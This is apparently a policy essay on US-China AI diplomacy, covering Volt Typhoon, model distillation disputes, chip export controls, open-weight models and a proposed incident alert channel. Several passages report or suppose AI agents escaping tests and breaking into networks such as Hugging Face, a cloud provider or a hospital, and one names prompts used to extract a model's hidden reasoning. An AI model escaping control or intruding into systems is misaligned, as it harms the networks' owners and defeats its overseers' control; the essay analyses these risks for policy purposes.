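Volt Typhoon is an American name for a long series of break-ins at US ports, water utilities, airports and other infrastructure. US officials say the hackers work for the Chinese state and want lasting access to these networks. A witness before the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) argued that such access could let Beijing coerce Washington or delay its decisions in a crisis. These break-ins make AI accidents easier to mistake for deliberate intrusions. If engineers at an American power company found an escaped Chinese AI agent in their network, they would probably suspect Volt Typhoon first.

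American specialists disagree about how well the campaign has worked. HSToday's *Volt Typhoon Was ‘Not Successful’ at Persisting in Critical Infrastructure, NSA Says* reports NSA official Kristina Walter's view that the group failed to keep its access. But Rob Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, told The Record that the group was still getting into US infrastructure and that there were compromised sites "we will never find". Both could be right if the agencies removed the intruders they knew about while others got in elsewhere. Each also has an interest in the answer, since the NSA wants to show success and Dragos sells protection.

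China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that Volt Typhoon is an international ransomware group, and that American agencies and security companies blame China to win budgets and contracts. The ministry relies on three 2024 reports from China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC, 2024) and two partners. ThreatMon, an American company, disputes part of this evidence, saying that CVERC completely mischaracterised changes to one of ThreatMon's reports, according to The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of ‘false and baseless’ claims*.

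Chinese officials may have been franker in private. Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* quotes a Wall Street Journal story about a secret meeting in December 2024, at which a Chinese official linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remark was indirect, but most of the American delegation took it as an admission. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check whether the delegation understood the remark correctly.

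In Salt Typhoon, a separate espionage campaign against American telephone companies, hackers got hold of officials' calls and text messages, according to SC Media's *US critical infrastructure attacks reportedly acknowledged by China*. In August 2025, CISA and foreign partners described a wider effort by Chinese state-sponsored hackers to gain long-term access to networks around the world. Beijing usually answers such charges in general terms. In December 2024, the US Treasury, which now leads the American side of the AI talks, said that a Chinese state-sponsored hacker had entered its workstations. China's Foreign Ministry called the accusation unfounded (Xin 2024, *US Treasury's hacking accusation unfounded*).

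China's accusations are just as broad. In its October 2024 report, CVERC alleged that American intelligence agencies had spied on China and Germany, disguised their attacks as other countries' work and planted backdoors in American-made equipment, according to CGTN's *Report denounces 'Volt Typhoon' as a political farce staged by U.S* (2024). A year later, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps the country's standard time. American officials rarely confirm or deny specific NSA operations. The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 support the general charge of mass surveillance, but they do not show that the US government invented Volt Typhoon.

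### Distillation

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek. The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September advisory also named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai.

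The three agencies said the campaigns used false accounts, resellers that strip out identifying data, and prompts meant to make a model write out its hidden reasoning, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that they accused one company, Moonshot, of drawing on 18 American models. The agencies wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying the government ordered them.

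China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), it said the allegations had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It also defended distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, and said American companies had extensively distilled Chinese models. Denying the allegations is compatible with defending distillation if the ministry means that Chinese companies distil models, but not by the methods or on the scale alleged.

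The ministry made another argument in July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), pointing out that Chinese models had come out very soon after American ones. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is too short to build a frontier model from scratch, but a developer can train a nearly finished model on another model's answers. The agencies accused Moonshot of using Fable's answers at this late stage.

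American companies are divided too. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter asking officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed it. A Chinese compliance specialist told Caixin that neither country's law clearly defines distillation. American security officials also worry about how distilled models are used. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* reports that some Chinese researchers use them, or propose to use them, for surveillance, military or cyber work. An analysis from Fudan University predicts that the accusations will lead to export controls and sanctions aimed more directly at models and algorithms.

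In the advisory, the agencies recommended that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. This could make an incident channel harder to trust, because a Chinese engineer who received logs from one of those companies during an emergency might wonder whether the company had altered the logs too.

### Chips and models

Beijing hoped to reopen discussion of chip controls at the September summit, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. The AI talks on 20 September did not cover them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened the controls.

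The new rule covers two ways around earlier restrictions. Exporters need a licence to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because the department sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted to China, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Data centres anywhere in the world need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power from such chips to companies headquartered in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

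Washington says it wants to keep sensitive technology from restricted countries and companies. China's Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and said it went against what the two sides had agreed. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Trump administration is divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). That division makes its next decision hard for Chinese officials to predict.

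Access to AI models is another grievance. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos. In response, Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use altogether. By mid-July, the government had lifted the order for Fable but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. The order applied to foreigners in general, so it is weak evidence that the US was targeting China specifically.

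Anthropic's refusal to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos was a company's decision, but Chinese officials have little reason to see Anthropic as neutral. Lim and Kok reported that in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the prospect of China moving ahead in AI a "grave danger" to the whole world, including the United States. Many American officials would find the refusal easy to defend because they would not want to give a Chinese institution a tool for finding software flaws while Volt Typhoon is still active.

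### When a warning is worth sending

A warning that helps a rival defend itself also reveals something about the sender. For example, suppose Washington sent Beijing a list of American utilities where it had found intruders. If Chinese state hackers were responsible, they would learn which of their break-ins were still undiscovered. A simple formula shows when a government might send a warning anyway:

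*a* × *H* > (*e* × *S*) + (*x* × *D*)

The left side is the expected harm to the sender that the warning prevents, where *H* is the size of the harm and *a* is how much the warning lowers the chance of it. The right side has two risks. The first is exposure, where *e* is the chance of revealing a secret source or method and *S* is the harm from losing it. The second is exploitation, where *x* is the chance that the rival uses the information to attack and *D* is the damage.

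The two examples below use invented numbers, with money in millions of dollars. In the first, the US government learns that a Californian company's model has accidentally broken into the Chinese cloud provider. Without a warning, there is a 5% chance that the Chinese government mistakes the accident for an attack and retaliates. A warning would lower that chance to 1%. In the second, an American intelligence agency has secretly read a criminal gang's messages and knows that the gang is about to exploit an unpatched flaw in software used in both countries.

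| | Escaped model | Criminal gang |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of harm (*a*) | 4 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Harm to the sender (*H*) | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| **Expected harm avoided** | **400** | **20** |
| Chance of exposing a secret (*e*) | 50% | 25% |
| Value of the secret (*S*) | 20 | 400 |
| Chance of exploitation (*x*) | 10% | 20% |
| Damage from exploitation (*D*) | 500 | 500 |
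| **Expected cost** | **10 + 50 = 60** | **100 + 100 = 200** |
| Decision | Send | Stay silent |

The gang threatens both countries, but Washington can protect its own systems without telling Beijing, so it gains little from sending a warning. It might still send a shorter one that leaves out the flaw and gives only the addresses of the gang's machines. This might reduce the chance of exposure to 2% and the chance of exploitation to 1%, which would lower the expected loss from sending the warning to 8 + 5 = 13. Even if the shorter warning lowers the chance of harm by only 1.5 percentage points, it prevents an expected loss of 15, which is just enough to justify sending it.

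Distrust affects both sides of the formula. A government that expects the other to misuse information will set *x* higher, and a warning does less good if the receiver does not believe it, which lowers *a*. In the first example, Washington would still save 80 at a cost of 60 if Beijing disbelieved four warnings out of five, but the second example has no such margin.

Each side has reasons to think these downsides are large. American officials remember the suspected leak of Microsoft's early warnings in 2025. Chinese officials can read what Jeannette Chu, a former US export control attaché in Beijing, said in favour of AI talks in July. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking whether Washington wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

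Companies sometimes risk less than governments do when they tell the other country about a software flaw. In September the American security company Calif announced it had built an AI-assisted tool that could get into WeChat accounts. Tencent, the app's Chinese owner, said it had fixed the problem after Calif reported it, according to a question in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026). Calif had no intelligence source to protect, and the flaw was in an app used mainly by Chinese people, so Americans had little to lose if the Chinese government learned of it early.

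The formula treats each warning as a single decision. A government that expects useful warnings in return has another reason to send one.

### Different ideas of the danger

According to Nikkei's account in The Next Web, American delegates recently warned senior Chinese officials not to rely on the Great Firewall, the system that filters internet traffic into and out of China. The warning makes technical sense. The firewall can block known addresses, but an AI agent could work from a rented server inside China or use a foreign connection that a Chinese company needs for business. A criminal in Shenzhen could also run an open-weight model locally.

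Chinese leaders may be less confident in the firewall than the story suggests. The claim that they are confident comes from one unnamed person familiar with the talks, and there is some evidence against it. China's internet regulator had just warned about "extreme AI loss of control risks", and The Next Web also reported private anxiety in Beijing about a future system as capable as Mythos.

Unnamed sources did better on a claim that events could test. On 4 September, Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that Bessent would lead AI talks with China in the middle of the month. A White House official replied that there was "currently no planned AI-related meeting in mid-September". Bessent led the talks on the 20th. The sources were roughly right about the date, though the official's denial may have been literally true when given. But sources who know when a meeting will take place do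 not necessarily know what Chinese leaders think.

Unofficial talks show a wider difference in priorities. Geopolitechs, whose writer has taken part in some of them, reports that Chinese participants mostly raised existing problems, such as chip restrictions, model registration and content rules. The Americans were more worried about catastrophes and loss of control over future agents. Some Chinese experts asked why the United States should lead on safety when it has no federal AI law. The Americans pointed to California's law and existing consumer protection rules. That account dates from May, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The accidents since May have made loss of control less hypothetical.

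China may also be more exposed than its officials admit. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the country's big platforms, built to meet the state's surveillance demands, would give a capable AI attacker an unusually large target. It suggests that Beijing may come to see its home-grown software as a weakness.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Bessent said in May that the two governments would discuss how to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Open-weight models are the hardest case because developers cannot recall them after release. If one country restricts access to its most dangerous models and the other releases similar ones freely, those restrictions achieve little.

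Chinese companies have strong reasons to keep releasing their models, since they want people at home and abroad to build on their technology. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any pressure to stop as a hidden attempt to hold China back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned that AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models as a security matter, as quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

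American policy makes such pressure hard to justify. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encourages open models and cites their "geostrategic value". According to China's Ministry of Commerce, nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. MacCarthy and Schonander propose leaving release policy alone and having experts work together on making safeguards harder to remove, a problem neither country has solved.

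A delay might be easier to accept than a ban. *Before parity* proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a model passes a clearly defined level above the current best. For an open-weight model, this would give defenders time with it before anyone could download the parameters. The developer could still release the model, though a few weeks later. Beijing would probably insist that the same rule apply to American companies, and the two governments would still need a public test of when a model is dangerous enough to delay.

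### What kind of agreement to seek

MacCarthy and Schonander's plan for experts to compare testing methods would require the least of each government, because neither side's safety measures would depend on the other's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this approach "parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander's example is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each government already had its own reasons to keep humans in control of the weapons, and the two negotiated only the announcement. This approach suits governments that distrust each other because there is no bargain for either to break. However, an exchange of testing methods would be of little use in the first hour of an incident.

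Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, wants a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines for AI-enabled cyberattacks, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. He told Reuters it was "now or never" for the talks. Agreed red lines would at least let each government know which actions the other considers most serious. But Beijing denies that Volt Typhoon is Chinese, so even with a rule against such break-ins, the two governments could still dispute who had broken it. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines should wait until smaller steps have built some confidence.

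Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, goes further. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, he wants agreements that would probably limit Chinese AI development to some extent, along with "modest constraints" on what American AI can do. He also wants tighter chip controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and thinks this would not rule out safety cooperation. Chinese officials could easily take his plan as proof that safety talks are meant to slow China down. The limits he wants would also depend on verification tools that are still years away.

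*Before parity*, written before the May summit, argues from the history of nuclear weapons that serious talks on control must wait until China has comparable capabilities. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese observers similarly believe that Washington seeks rules when its lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large.

Until the two countries reach parity, the essay recommends that both promise not to attack civilian infrastructure. It would also link closer cooperation to changes in China's behaviour in cyberspace. In exchange for restraint, Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos to test the code of a few important Chinese companies, with a cap on usage. Waiting for parity is a problem because nobody knows when it has arrived. By autumn 2026 a Chinese model had matched Mythos 5 on some British tests, but the best American models had already moved ahead.

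Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks an alert system could start now, because it requires only that both countries be vulnerable. He thinks points of contact, incident categories and emergency procedures would help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. George Chen of The Asia Group, an American advisory firm, told Lim and Kok that the substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". That trust matters more for denials and red lines than for technical facts that engineers can check.

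Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also thought an alert system was feasible but questioned whether the governments would use it well. Kyle Chan, the Brookings researcher who has called for emergency channels, said before the September summit that his expectations were "very low". He was largely right, though the two governments agreed to set up a channel.

Chinese officials publicly support the talks, but with conditions. The Ministry of Commerce offered "constructive and professional discussions" on equal terms, and in the same statement threatened countermeasures over distillation. Days after the summit, the Foreign Ministry called for the UN to have a central role in AI governance, The Express Tribune reported. Some Chinese analysts worry that a deal between two powers would damage China's claim to speak for developing countries. They also think that inspecting a model's internal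 parameters would probably be unacceptable to Beijing, while testing it only from outside might leave too much unchecked.

Critics in Washington can argue that talks help Beijing, because Chinese officials gain information and a chance to ask for better chips in return for promises that nobody can check. Nikkei's report that Beijing wanted to reopen the question of export controls gives some support to the point about chips. But so far the talks have not brought China looser controls, and Washington tightened them two months after the talks began. The talks do risk giving away information, but that risk depends on what the two sides share, and Chu's argument shows that Americans expect to learn something too.

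Agreement among these experts is weaker evidence than it looks. Da Wei, who sees Beijing as more confident and therefore more restrained, works at the same Tsinghua centre as Sun and Xiao Qian. Chan works at Brookings, which is the centre's partner in the unofficial dialogue and published MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal. People who take part in such dialogues often know the officials well, but they are also likely to think talking is useful.

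### Keeping penalties out of the channel

The disputes over distillation and chips would give a Chinese company an extra reason to hide an accident. Suppose its model escaped from a test and broke into an American hospital's network. A full account might show that the company had trained the model on Claude's answers, or run it on chips that American rules barred it from using, and the US government could respond with sanctions.

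The two governments could promise not to use the contents of an alert in sanctions, export or criminal cases. Beijing might not believe such a promise, since many Chinese observers think that Congress or a later president could undo whatever the current president agrees to. Asking for less information would be safer. To protect the hospital, American engineers need to know which machines the model entered, when, and whether the company has stopped it, but not how the company trained the model or which chips it used.
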